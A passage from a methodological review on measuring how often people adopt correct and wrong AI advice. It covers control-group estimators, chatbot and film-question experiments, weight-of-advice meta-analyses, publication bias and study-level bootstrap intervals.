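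A more recent experiment found the same pattern for outright adoption. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people received AI advice that contradicted their first answer on 206 trials of a reasoning task. They adopted the advice 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence in that answer at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% when they had rated it at the highest. If a pooled analysis leaves out confidence, differences in how sure people were will therefore look like differences between domains.

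The experiment does not establish that the integration stage is the part of reliance that stays the same across domains, because it compared movement only between two labels within each task. Checks with participants from other regions also gave mixed results. The coefficient for belief in the adviser was 0.24 in the United States, 0.22 in the United Kingdom and 0.10 in Asia, where it was not clearly different from zero. The effect of confidence had the same sign in all three, but it was about 40% smaller in Asia than in the United States.

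The team also tested 37 dermatologists with a real classifier, in the experiment that supplied the biopsy dataset. Only about 30% of their responses counted as activated, whether the advice was labeled as AI or human. More experienced dermatologists responded less often. The coefficient for prior belief was negative, whereas it was positive in the lay tasks, but the estimate was far too imprecise to show a real difference in direction.

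*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) turns the idea into a predictive model with two small neural networks. The activation network predicts the probability q that a person revises their first answer after seeing the advice, and the integration network predicts the revised answer. The model's final answer is the first answer with probability 1 − q and the predicted revision with probability q. The inputs are the first answer, the advice and facts about the person such as age. On participants left out of training, the activation network ranked a random activated response above a random unactivated one more than 81% of the time, and the integration network explained 73% of the variance in how far activated people moved.

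They then used the model to choose how much to exaggerate the confidence displayed with the advice. The exaggerated version raised the final accuracy of new American participants in nearly all tasks. It also raised British participants' accuracy, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, although the model was trained only on data from Americans. The model's predictions thus held for new people in both countries, but the participants answered the same kinds of question as in the training data, and the advice again came from averaged human answers.

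## Inferring reliance when no first answer was recorded

Adoption rates and the activation-integration model both use a person's first answer, which one-stage experiments don't collect. Agreement rates in these experiments also include people who would have chosen the same answer without seeing the AI's advice.

### The control-group estimator

An experimenter can separate persuasion from coincidence by having a second group answer the same questions without AI. Let q0 be the share of unaided people who choose the answer that the AI recommends, and q1 the share of advised people who choose it. If the two groups are alike, a share q0 of the advised people would have agreed with the AI anyway. The remaining 1 − q0 would have disagreed, and some share r of them adopts the advice:

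q1 = q0 + (1 − q0) × r

Solving for r gives the adoption rate:

r = (q1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q0)

The advice raised the agreement rate from q0 = 0.40 to q1 = 0.58. This is a gain of 18 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the adoption rate r is 0.30.

When the AI gives wrong advice in a two-answer task, everyone who rejects it is right, so the adoption rate is simply the fall in accuracy divided by unaided accuracy. If 80% of people are right alone and 60% are right with wrong advice, a quarter of the right answers have been lost, so the adoption rate is 25%.

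The estimator assumes that the groups are comparable. If the advised people would have chosen the AI's answer 45% of the time without advice, rather than 40%, the true rate in the example is 13 ÷ 55, or 24%. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, provided both groups see the same cases.

It also assumes that the advice drives nobody away from the AI's answer. Suppose that one in ten of the people who would have agreed with the AI choose something else because they distrust it. This lowers agreement by 4 points, so 22 of every 60 people who would have disagreed must have adopted the AI's answer, and the true rate is 37%. The estimator gives only the net effect of people moving toward the AI's answer and away from it.

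The method is also less precise than comparing each person's answers before and after the advice. With 100 people in each group, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Recording first answers from a single group of 100 would cut that to about 6 points.

### Setting awkward estimates to zero

Berger and colleagues used this estimator for the four of their ten datasets that had no first answers. They computed a rate for each case, such as each hotel review, and averaged the rates within a dataset. They entered zero when a rate was negative, when a ratio exceeded 1, or when the whole control group already agreed with the AI.

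| Part of the rule | Rates for individual cases | Average without the rule | Average with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative becomes zero | 0.30, −0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Above 1 becomes zero | 0.90, 0.90, 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unanimous control group becomes zero | 0.30, 0.30, undefined | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the advice has no effect and the two rates differ from zero only by chance, but the rule removes the negative error and keeps the positive one. In the last row, every unaided person gave the AI's answer, so the case contains no information about adoption. The rule still counts it as a rejection.

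The case in the middle row should never arise with the formula above, because q1 cannot exceed 1 and so r cannot either. Berger and colleagues describe ratios above 1 as a sign that people moved away from the advice. That would be true of the share of disagreement that remains, (1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0), but not of the adoption rate. If their code applies the rule to the adoption rate, the rule has no effect. If someone applies it to a measure that can exceed 1, such as the weight of advice, it will record some of the strongest reliance in the data as no reliance.

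The first part matters most when few people judge each case. In the hotel-review experiment, each review had five unaided judgments. Suppose that five advised people also judged each review, that the advice had no influence, and that everyone in both groups chose the AI's answer with probability one half. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the rule would give an adoption rate of 19%. With 100 people in each group, it would give about 6%.

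Keeping the negative rates still biases the average. In the five-person example it becomes −19%, because the cases in which the control group happens to agree with the AI have tiny denominators and produce huge negative rates. A better method is to add up the extra agreement over all cases and divide once by the total room for change, which gives the correct value of zero in this example.

The other three datasets had more than 90 unaided people per case, so the rule probably changes the ten-dataset average of 20% for wrong advice by no more than a few percentage points. The rule inflates low rates more than high ones, and people adopt wrong advice less often than correct advice, so it tends to make them look worse at telling the two apart.

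### Experiments with no unaided group

The estimator can't be used if nobody answered without AI. In the car-price experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, had assessed every car in advance and was right about 75% of them. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of 3,840 decisions. Of all decisions, 20.8% were overrides of correct advice and 9.7% were overrides of wrong advice, so people rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice.

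Many of them may have misjudged those cars without help, so it does not follow that they adopted 61% of the wrong advice. The adoption rates depend on how accurate people would have been alone, which the experiment did not measure.

| Assumed accuracy without AI | Implied adoption of correct advice | Implied adoption of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 22% |
| 60% | 31% | 35% |

Whether these buyers adopted correct advice more or less readily than wrong advice depends on a ten-point difference in a quantity the experiment didn't measure. Its data can still be used to compare its interfaces, since people were assigned to them at random, but can't provide an adoption rate for a pool.

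An older experiment has a similar problem. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested categories from BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) assessed this experiment as one of nine primary studies of AI in diagnosis and reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong.

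That fall is not an adoption rate, because it compares images that had correct suggestions with images that had incorrect ones. Suppose radiologists read 80% of the first set correctly and 30% of the second. If they would have read 70% of the second set correctly without help, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points, which is 57% of the answers they would have got right. If those images were hard and they would have read only 35% correctly, the drop is 5 points, or 14%. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a reader who gets an image wrong may not have chosen the suggested category. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large the harm is.

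### A chatbot that people can choose to open

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports much higher figures from three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known question of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

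Participants could choose whether to open a GPT-4o chatbot shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the appealing wrong one, each with a short justification. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77 against 65 on a scale of 100), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

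Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In the second experiment, half of the participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. After opening the chatbot, they followed wrong answers about as often as participants without the limit (72% against 75%). In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback.

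People who reject wrong advice can still answer incorrectly. Across all three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7%.

These figures describe agreement after opening the chatbot, and the wrong answer was one that many people would have given anyway. But unlike the car-price experiment, the first and third experiments measured accuracy without AI, so the control-group method applies. For correct advice, q0 and q1 are the accuracies without and with AI. For wrong advice, the shortcut gives the share of right answers that people lost. It also works for open-ended puzzles because it counts only people who would have been right alone, the same group that forms the denominator of the pooled wrong-advice rate.

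| Experiment | Right alone | Right, correct advice available | Right, wrong advice available | Implied adoption of correct advice | Implied adoption of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 46% | 31% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 45% | 28% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% | 29% |

The last two columns cover every puzzle for which the chatbot was available, including those where nobody opened it. Across all these puzzles, people gave up about three in ten right answers for wrong advice.

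Pay and feedback doubled the rejections but barely changed either rate. Unaided accuracy on the puzzles rose from 42% to 64%. Someone who knows the answer is better placed to reject a wrong one, so at least part of the rise in rejections came from better puzzle-solving rather than more suspicion of the chatbot. The unaided figures in the third experiment rest on one puzzle per person, so the implied rates for wrong advice have standard errors of roughly 7 and 5 percentage points, which are too large to rule out a moderate drop in reliance.

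The first experiment's two rates give a d′ of 0.40 and a c of 0.29, while the averages from the ten pooled datasets give 0.43 and 0.63. By these measures, the chatbot's users distinguished correct from incorrect advice about as well as the people in the older experiments, and were less reluctant to take advice.

### Questions that people can decline to answer

Most experiments require participants to answer, but outside them people who don't know can often say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

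In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments added payment for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These experiments also scored correctness, which allows the same calculation as for the puzzles.

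| Experiment | Payment | Declined, without AI → with AI | Right, without AI → with AI | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, advice on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 64% |
| 2, advice on request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 48% |
| 3, advice on request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 61% |
| 3, advice on request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 41% |
| 4, advice always shown | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 74% |
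| 4, advice always shown | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 48% |

People gave up far more right answers than in the puzzle experiments, and payment reduced the loss in all three comparisons. The penalty may be one reason for the difference, since a wrong answer in the puzzle experiments cost only the missed bonus. Payment also made people ask for advice less often. In the third film experiment, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

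Letting participants decline to answer identifies people with no answer of their own, whom an ordinary control-group estimate does not separate out. In the third experiment, without payment, people working alone got 28% of the questions right and 40% wrong, and declined the other 32%. With AI available, 87% of answers were wrong and almost nobody declined. So nearly all the people who had no answer of their own gave one, while about four in ten of those who would have been right stayed right. In an experiment that forces a choice, people with no answer have to guess. Some of their guesses match the AI by luck, and the rest look like considered disagreement. The measured adoption rate therefore depends partly on how many participants had no opinion to begin with.

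### Comparing 20% with 80%

In the pooled datasets, people adopted 20% of wrong contrary advice, and in the first chatbot experiment they followed 80% of wrong answers. Much of the gap arises because the first rate counts only wrong advice that contradicted a person's own answer, while the second counts all wrong answers. The two rates are therefore not enough to show that one group was stubborn and the other gullible.

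| Measure for wrong advice | Rate |
|---|---|
| Puzzles: agreement after opening the chatbot | 80% |
| Puzzles: right answers lost after opening the chatbot | about 59% |
| Puzzles: right answers lost whenever the chatbot was available | 31% |
| Ten pooled datasets: right first answers given up | 20% |

The second row divides the 31% by 53%, the share of puzzles on which people opened the chatbot when it was set to be wrong. This assumes that those who opened it would have done as well alone as everyone else. The difference between 80% and 59% comes from people who would have made the same mistake unaided. The figure to compare with 20% is 31% if people who never looked at the advice are included, or 59% if they are excluded. In most of the pooled experiments everyone saw the advice, so 59% is the closer match, and the gap of 39 points still needs explaining.

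Selection is one possible explanation, since people who open a chatbot may be those who most want to be told the answer. Shaw argued in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that showing people an AI's answer is different from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. The puzzle data partly support selection, because participants who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. But people who opened it often were not noticeably weaker at reasoning. In the second experiment, those who opened it at least twice scored the same on a short intelligence test as those who rarely or never did.

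The film experiments test more directly whether selection produces the high rates. In the fourth, the advice appeared beside every question, so participants did not choose when to see it, and unpaid participants lost 74% of their right answers. In the third, unpaid participants lost 61% and asked for advice on 88% of the questions, which works out at about 69% per request. With payment, the rates were 48% when the advice was always shown and 54% per request. The two experiments used different participants, so small differences mean little. But if selection were producing the high rates, they should have fallen sharply when everyone saw the advice, and they did not.

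Another candidate is commitment to a first answer, which six of the ten pooled datasets recorded. The rearrest experiment varied whether people gave a first answer and found no clear difference in accuracy, but people can use advice differently and still be similarly accurate. In the small reasoning experiment, people with the least confidence in their first answers adopted 82% of contrary advice, so writing down an answer evidently doesn't keep adoption low if the person doubts it. None of the chatbot experiments varied whether people gave a first answer, so how much this lowers adoption in a chatbot task is unknown.

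The kind of AI differs too. Almost all of the pooled advisers supplied only a label, perhaps with a probability, while the chatbot produced fluent arguments for its wrong answers. This difference could well matter, but no experiment described so far compared the two kinds of adviser on the same task with the same errors. Model strength is a poor explanation. Step 3.5 Flash failed on film questions that newer models often got right, and people lost more right answers to it than to GPT-4o on the puzzles. Marcoccia and colleagues also never told participants which model they were using.

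Difficulty fits the overall order better. The pooled figures imply that people were right alone about 69% of the time, compared with 46% on the puzzles and 28% on the films, and the share of right answers lost rises as accuracy falls. But when pay and feedback made the same puzzles easier for people, the share lost didn't detectably change. And in the hotel-review task, where unaided people did little better than chance, they took too little advice. People's ability to check an answer may matter more. They can work through a puzzle again, but someone who vaguely remembers a turtle in a film has nothing to test the AI's claim against. These experiments can't settle that, because the films and the puzzles also differ in the adviser, the payments and how often the advice was wrong.

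An estimate for a new setting depends as much on how people get the advice as on the task. If staff open a chatbot on about half of their cases, as the puzzle-solvers did, 31% is the relevant kind of figure, and it will rise if they start opening the chatbot more often. If the software shows advice on every case, 31% is too low even for the same staff and puzzles, unless the people who had been ignoring the chatbot also ignore the advice they are shown.

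## Meta-analyses of published summary results

Most experiments on advice have no public trial records. Many papers report a mean, a standard deviation and the number of people in each condition, without separating the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong. Researchers have pooled such summaries from two kinds of study. Studies of how far people move towards numerical advice yield a reliance coefficient, but few of them use advice from AI. The others measure how well people perform with AI, which doesn't yield a reliance coefficient.

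### Pooling means and standard deviations

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. All of them then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half were told it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 (SD 0.37) with the algorithm label and 0.30 (SD 0.35) with the human label.

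An analyst can pool such weights directly because a weight of 0.45 is the same relative movement whether the answer is in pounds or kilometres. The standard error of each mean is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the square root of the number of people, about 0.04 here.

Outcomes such as diagnostic accuracy, minutes per task and essay grades have no common unit. A standardised effect size gives them one by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. In the photograph experiment, the effect size is (0.45 − 0.30) ÷ 0.36, or 0.42. Hedges' g, the version used in both AI meta-analyses below, also corrects a slight upward bias in small samples. The correction is about 4% with ten people per group and under half a percent with a hundred.

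A random-effects model lets true values vary between studies, but it needs an extra level when one study supplies several results. For example, if an experiment compares three interfaces with the same control group, an unusually weak control group makes all three look good. A three-level model therefore separates sampling error, differences between results from the same study, and differences between studies.

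I-squared is the percentage of the variation in results between studies that does not come from sampling error. It rises with the number of people per study, so it does not measure how much the studies disagree, though people often read it that way. Suppose the true average weight on advice varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.16, and individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.36. I-squared would be about 50% with five people per study, 91% with 50 and 99% with 500, although the true averages vary by the same amount in all three cases. A value above 90% means that most of the variation reflects real differences between studies, but those differences may be small.

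### Average weights from 129 datasets

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 average weights from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The overall weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These categories reflect what the experimenters told participants about the adviser, such as whether the adviser was a novice or an expert, and not how accurate the advice was.

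The difference between 32% and 37% is uncertain. The two categories differ in a regression with several predictors (p = 0.037), but the paper's discussion treats them as no different.

Bailey and colleagues found that age, gender and a country's individualism had no effect on how far people moved toward the advice. This gives mild support for applying a coefficient to new people, at least those between 18 and 65, the ages that nearly all the data cover. The type of question mattered more. With neutrally described advisers, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast.

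The narrow confidence interval describes only the average. The estimated variances within and between studies add up to 0.027, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.16. If the true weights are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about 0.07 and 0.71. The paper attributes 57% of the variation to differences within studies and 43% to differences between them, but its variance estimates imply roughly the reverse. One pair of labels is probably swapped, which doesn't affect the total. Either way, a large part of the variation arises between conditions of the same study, so differences in subject matter can't explain all of it.

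The average is also slightly too high, because experimenters usually record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice.

### From human advisers to AI

Bailey and colleagues finished collecting studies in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three of their 53 articles compared human with algorithmic or statistical advisers, and those articles supplied eight of the 129 datasets. Their analysis had no variable for whether the adviser was a machine. Their table lists the photograph experiment with a single weight of 0.38, halfway between the results for the two labels.

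The algorithm label added 0.15 in that experiment, but an analyst could not apply that figure as a correction elsewhere. In the same series of experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants gave the human expert the most weight on average. By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* reports two preregistered experiments in which Darrah, Cheung and colleagues gave identical advice under different labels. They also gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, expecting this to put people off it. Participants still discounted the advice less when they believed that an algorithm had at least partly produced it.

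A meta-analysis summarised in AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to accept a recommendation. But Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for one source did not predict whether or how they used its forecasts.

The setting may matter as much as whether advice is labelled human or algorithmic. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports on 49 contestants on a Norwegian television show who could win about $10,000 by estimating quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day. Contestants could ask for an estimate from family, celebrities or viewers in their home town, and they gave this advice an average weight of 0.58. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment by Pálfi and colleagues, in which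 general practitioners gave a cancer-risk algorithm a weight of 0.54 on hypothetical patients. Both figures are well above 0.39. The game show differed from a typical laboratory study in its stakes, difficulty and publicity, so its high weight has no single obvious cause.

Contestants also chose when to ask for advice, as chatbot users do, but fewer than 5% of the studies in the meta-analysis examined optional advice. For numerical advice from an AI that people know little about, 0.39 is a reasonable first guess, but the range from 0.07 to 0.71 describes the uncertainty much better than the confidence interval does.

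### Ignoring, copying and compromising

An average weight combines how many people respond to advice with how far those people move toward it. The activation-integration model separates the two. Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain that individual weights often cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1, because many people keep their own estimate, average it with the advice, or copy the advice.

The dual-hurdle model, which Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe, treats these as separate decisions. A person first declines the advice, adopts it in full or compromises. A regression predicts the probability of each choice from variables such as the distance between the first answer and the advice. For people who compromise, a second regression predicts how far they move, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

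average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × their average movement

The table below compares three combinations with the same total. Each pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and the AI estimates 40%. The last two columns show how many pathologists' revised estimates would cross treatment thresholds of 25% and 35%.

| Response to the advice | Average weight | Final estimate above 25% | Final estimate above 35% |
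|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 39% of the way | 0.39 | 100% | 0% |
| 61% ignore it, 39% copy it | 0.39 | 39% | 39% |
| 30% ignore it, 10% copy it, 60% move 48% of the way | 0.39 | 70% | 10% |

If the AI is wrong, the same average weight could mean that it misleads every pathologist or none of them.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was relatively rare. The mix of responses varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. A new domain could therefore have the usual average weight on advice but a very different share of people who ignore the AI.

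The model can also identify which part of people's response to advice an effect changes. In Himmelstein and Budescu's re-analysis of data from Logg and colleagues, the algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice outright but did not explain how far people moved toward it when they compromised. Similarly, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that labels affected whether people responded to advice more than how much they then adjusted.

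None of this can be recovered from a mean and a standard deviation, although the standard deviation gives some indication. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29. The photograph experiment had a larger one, 0.37, so many of the weights must have been towards 0 or 1.

### Performance with AI in 2024 and 2026

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

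On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The second average combines a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people outperformed the AI with a loss of 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. It therefore depends on how many experiments used tasks at which the AI was better than the participants.

In October 2026, the same team published a successor that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

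| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Gain over people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| I-squared for the gain | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Difference from the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| I-squared for the difference | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The two sets of studies agree even though they hardly overlap. However, the estimated loss of 0.35 is based on much less data than the total number of papers suggests. It comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most of the newer papers didn't test the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 when eight outlying experiments are left out. A small part of the loss may also come from using whichever scored higher in the experiment, people or AI, as the baseline. If the two are equally good, the higher score tends to overstate their true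 performance by chance, and with 50 people in the unaided group this would produce an apparent loss of about 0.06.

AI agents did nearly all the work. The team started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. A search agent then followed citations forwards and backwards from every qualifying paper, which brought the total to 15,495. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, read the full texts, accepted 420 and extracted the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The process repeats on a schedule, and each newly accepted paper becomes a starting point for the next search.

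An agent from a different model family, Claude Fable 5.1, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if the checker never missed an error, finding none in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They warn that different models can make the same mistakes and that an early mistake affects everything after it. They excluded preprints and non-English papers.

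The meta-analyses' comparisons between kinds of experiment are exploratory. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing explanations made no detectable difference to how much people with AI improved on people alone, but in the 2026 meta-analysis the gains were larger in experiments with explanations. Chance or differences in the AI systems or tasks could explain the change.

### Accuracy does not identify reliance

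The gain of 0.53 shows that people with AI usually outperform people without it, so they must be using the AI, but it does not show how often they adopt correct advice and how often they adopt wrong advice. Accuracy with advice depends on both rates, and many pairs of rates produce the same accuracy.

In the earlier example, a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 77% of the time, with two possible answers and independent mistakes. If the person adopts 34% of correct contrary advice and 20% of wrong contrary advice, the assisted-accuracy formula gives an accuracy of 74.6%, the same as for every other row of this table.

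| Adoption of wrong advice | Adoption of correct advice | Accuracy with advice | d′ | c | Share of all AI errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | 74.6% | 0.92 | 1.18 | 34% |
| 20% | 34.0% | 74.6% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 44% |
| 50% | 54.9% | 74.6% | 0.12 | −0.06 | 65% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 74.6% | −0.14 | −0.77 | 86% |

People in the first row accept little advice but choose it well. Those in the last row are slightly more likely to adopt wrong advice than correct advice, but still gain 4.6 points because they copy an AI that is more accurate than they are. A hospital that wanted to know what share of the AI's errors its staff would let through could not tell whether it was 34% or 86%.

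Accuracy figures from real experiments also don't show how often people adopted correct or wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, these figures fit any adoption rate for wrong advice from 0% to 100%, when paired with a rate for correct advice between 43% and 88%.

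Standardising the effect loses more information. Experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis measured accuracy on between 15 and 500 images. With fewer images, scores vary more by chance, which raises the standard deviation and lowers g. If all participants were equally able, the gain of 4.6 points in the table would be a g of 0.40 with 15 images and 2.3 with 500. Real participants differ in ability, which narrows this gap, but two experiments with identical adoption rates can still have quite different effect sizes.

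The loss of 0.35 does not imply under-reliance either, because accepting wrong advice can cause the same loss, as in the experiments that Guo and colleagues discuss.

### Reporting that makes reliance recoverable

For a task with two answers, we can estimate adoption rates from four percentages: accuracy with and without advice, reported separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. These percentages distinguish the second and third rows of the table. When the AI is right, accuracy rises from 70% to 80.2% in the second row and to 86.5% in the third. When it is wrong, accuracy falls from 70% to 56% in the second row and to 35% in the third. The second row's adoption rates are therefore (80.2 − 70) ÷ 30 = 34% for correct advice and (70 − 56) ÷ 70 = 20% for incorrect advice. This calculation is the control-group estimator and relies on the same assumptions.

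When a task has more than two possible answers, a meta-analysis can count every adoption of wrong advice only if the paper also reports how often people chose the AI's particular wrong answer, with and without seeing it. For numerical tasks, the paper should report what share of people ignored the advice, what share copied it, and how far everyone else moved on average. It should also state how it handled small gaps between a person's first estimate and the advice, and advice weights outside 0 to 1.

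Trial records with an identifier for each person and case would supply all of this, along with sound standard errors, but such records are scarce. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) noted this scarcity after re-examining the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, mainly to study feedback. Most of the papers reported only average performance over all trials.

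### Selective publication

Selective publication can bias a pooled coefficient even if every published number is correct. Suppose people adopt 20% of wrong advice in every study, each study has 40 independent trials with wrong advice, and only studies that observe a rate of at least 25% are published. About a quarter of the studies would qualify by chance, and their average rate would be 28%. Adding more studies selected this way would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

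Publication bias can distort a rate even when editors don't select papers for that rate. For example, a paper showing that a new interface reduces over-reliance is easier to publish if people using the ordinary interface happened to adopt wrong advice unusually often. An analyst who collects only the ordinary-interface groups to estimate normal behaviour would then overestimate how often people adopt wrong advice.

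The usual check for publication bias is whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a larger effect to reach statistical significance. Bailey and colleagues found this pattern in the weights of advice. A standard correction, which adds the studies that seem to be missing, reduced the weight for high-quality advisers from 0.48 to 0.41 and the weight for neutral advisers to 0.36. The gap between them fell from 0.11 to 0.05, although a separate test found no significant bias within either category. Both AI meta-analyses found the pattern in the gain over people alone, but not in the comparison with the better of person and AI. In the 2026 data, however, the correction added no studies and left the gain at 0.53.

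These checks for selective publication are less reliable for adoption rates. With 100 independent trials, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for a rate of 20% and 4.9 for a rate of 40%. Up to 50%, higher rates therefore have larger standard errors even if researchers publish everything, and this pattern can look like selective publication. Small and large studies may also find different rates for reasons unrelated to publication, for example because the small ones recruit doctors and the large ones recruit online workers.

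## Resampling whole studies to measure uncertainty

A different set of experiments would not have given a pooled adoption rate for correct advice of exactly 34%. An interval around this estimate should show how far off it could be, but its width depends on whether the analyst imagines different trials, different people or different experiments. To apply a coefficient in a new domain, an analyst needs to know how much it varies between experiments. Study-level resampling, a form of the bootstrap, measures this variation.

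### The bootstrap

Ideally, we would measure uncertainty by repeating the research many times and seeing how much the answer varies. The bootstrap imitates this by treating the existing data as if they were the population and drawing new samples from them. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes a student who timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and found an average of 9.21 minutes. A computer draws ten values at random from those ten, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It averages them and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages, 0.42 minutes, estimates the standard error. The middle 95% of the averages run from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, which is called a percentile interval.

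The bootstrap does not improve the estimate itself, because its samples centre on 9.21 rather than on the true average. Drawing more samples only reduces the bootstrap's own random noise. Hesterberg considers 1,000 samples enough for rough work and advises 10,000 or more when accuracy matters.

Hesterberg also advises drawing bootstrap samples the same way the original sample was drawn. Pooled reliance data has three layers, with trials grouped by participant and participants grouped by study. Resampling trials shows how the estimate would vary if the same people in the same experiments had answered other questions of the same kind. Resampling participants shows how it would vary with other recruits. Liu and Sinchaisri drew 20,000 samples of 69 players, with replacement, from the 69 in their forecasting game. Their interval of 0.37 to 0.71 for the weight on a human expert's advice therefore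 accounts for other people playing the same game, but not for a different game. Resampling whole studies also accounts for differences in tasks, AI systems and instructions.

The procedure for study-level resampling is as follows:

1. From the K available studies, draw K with replacement.
2. Keep all the trials of each study drawn. A study drawn twice enters as two separate studies.
3. Re-estimate the coefficient exactly as before, with the same weights and exclusions.
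4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimates as the ends of the interval.

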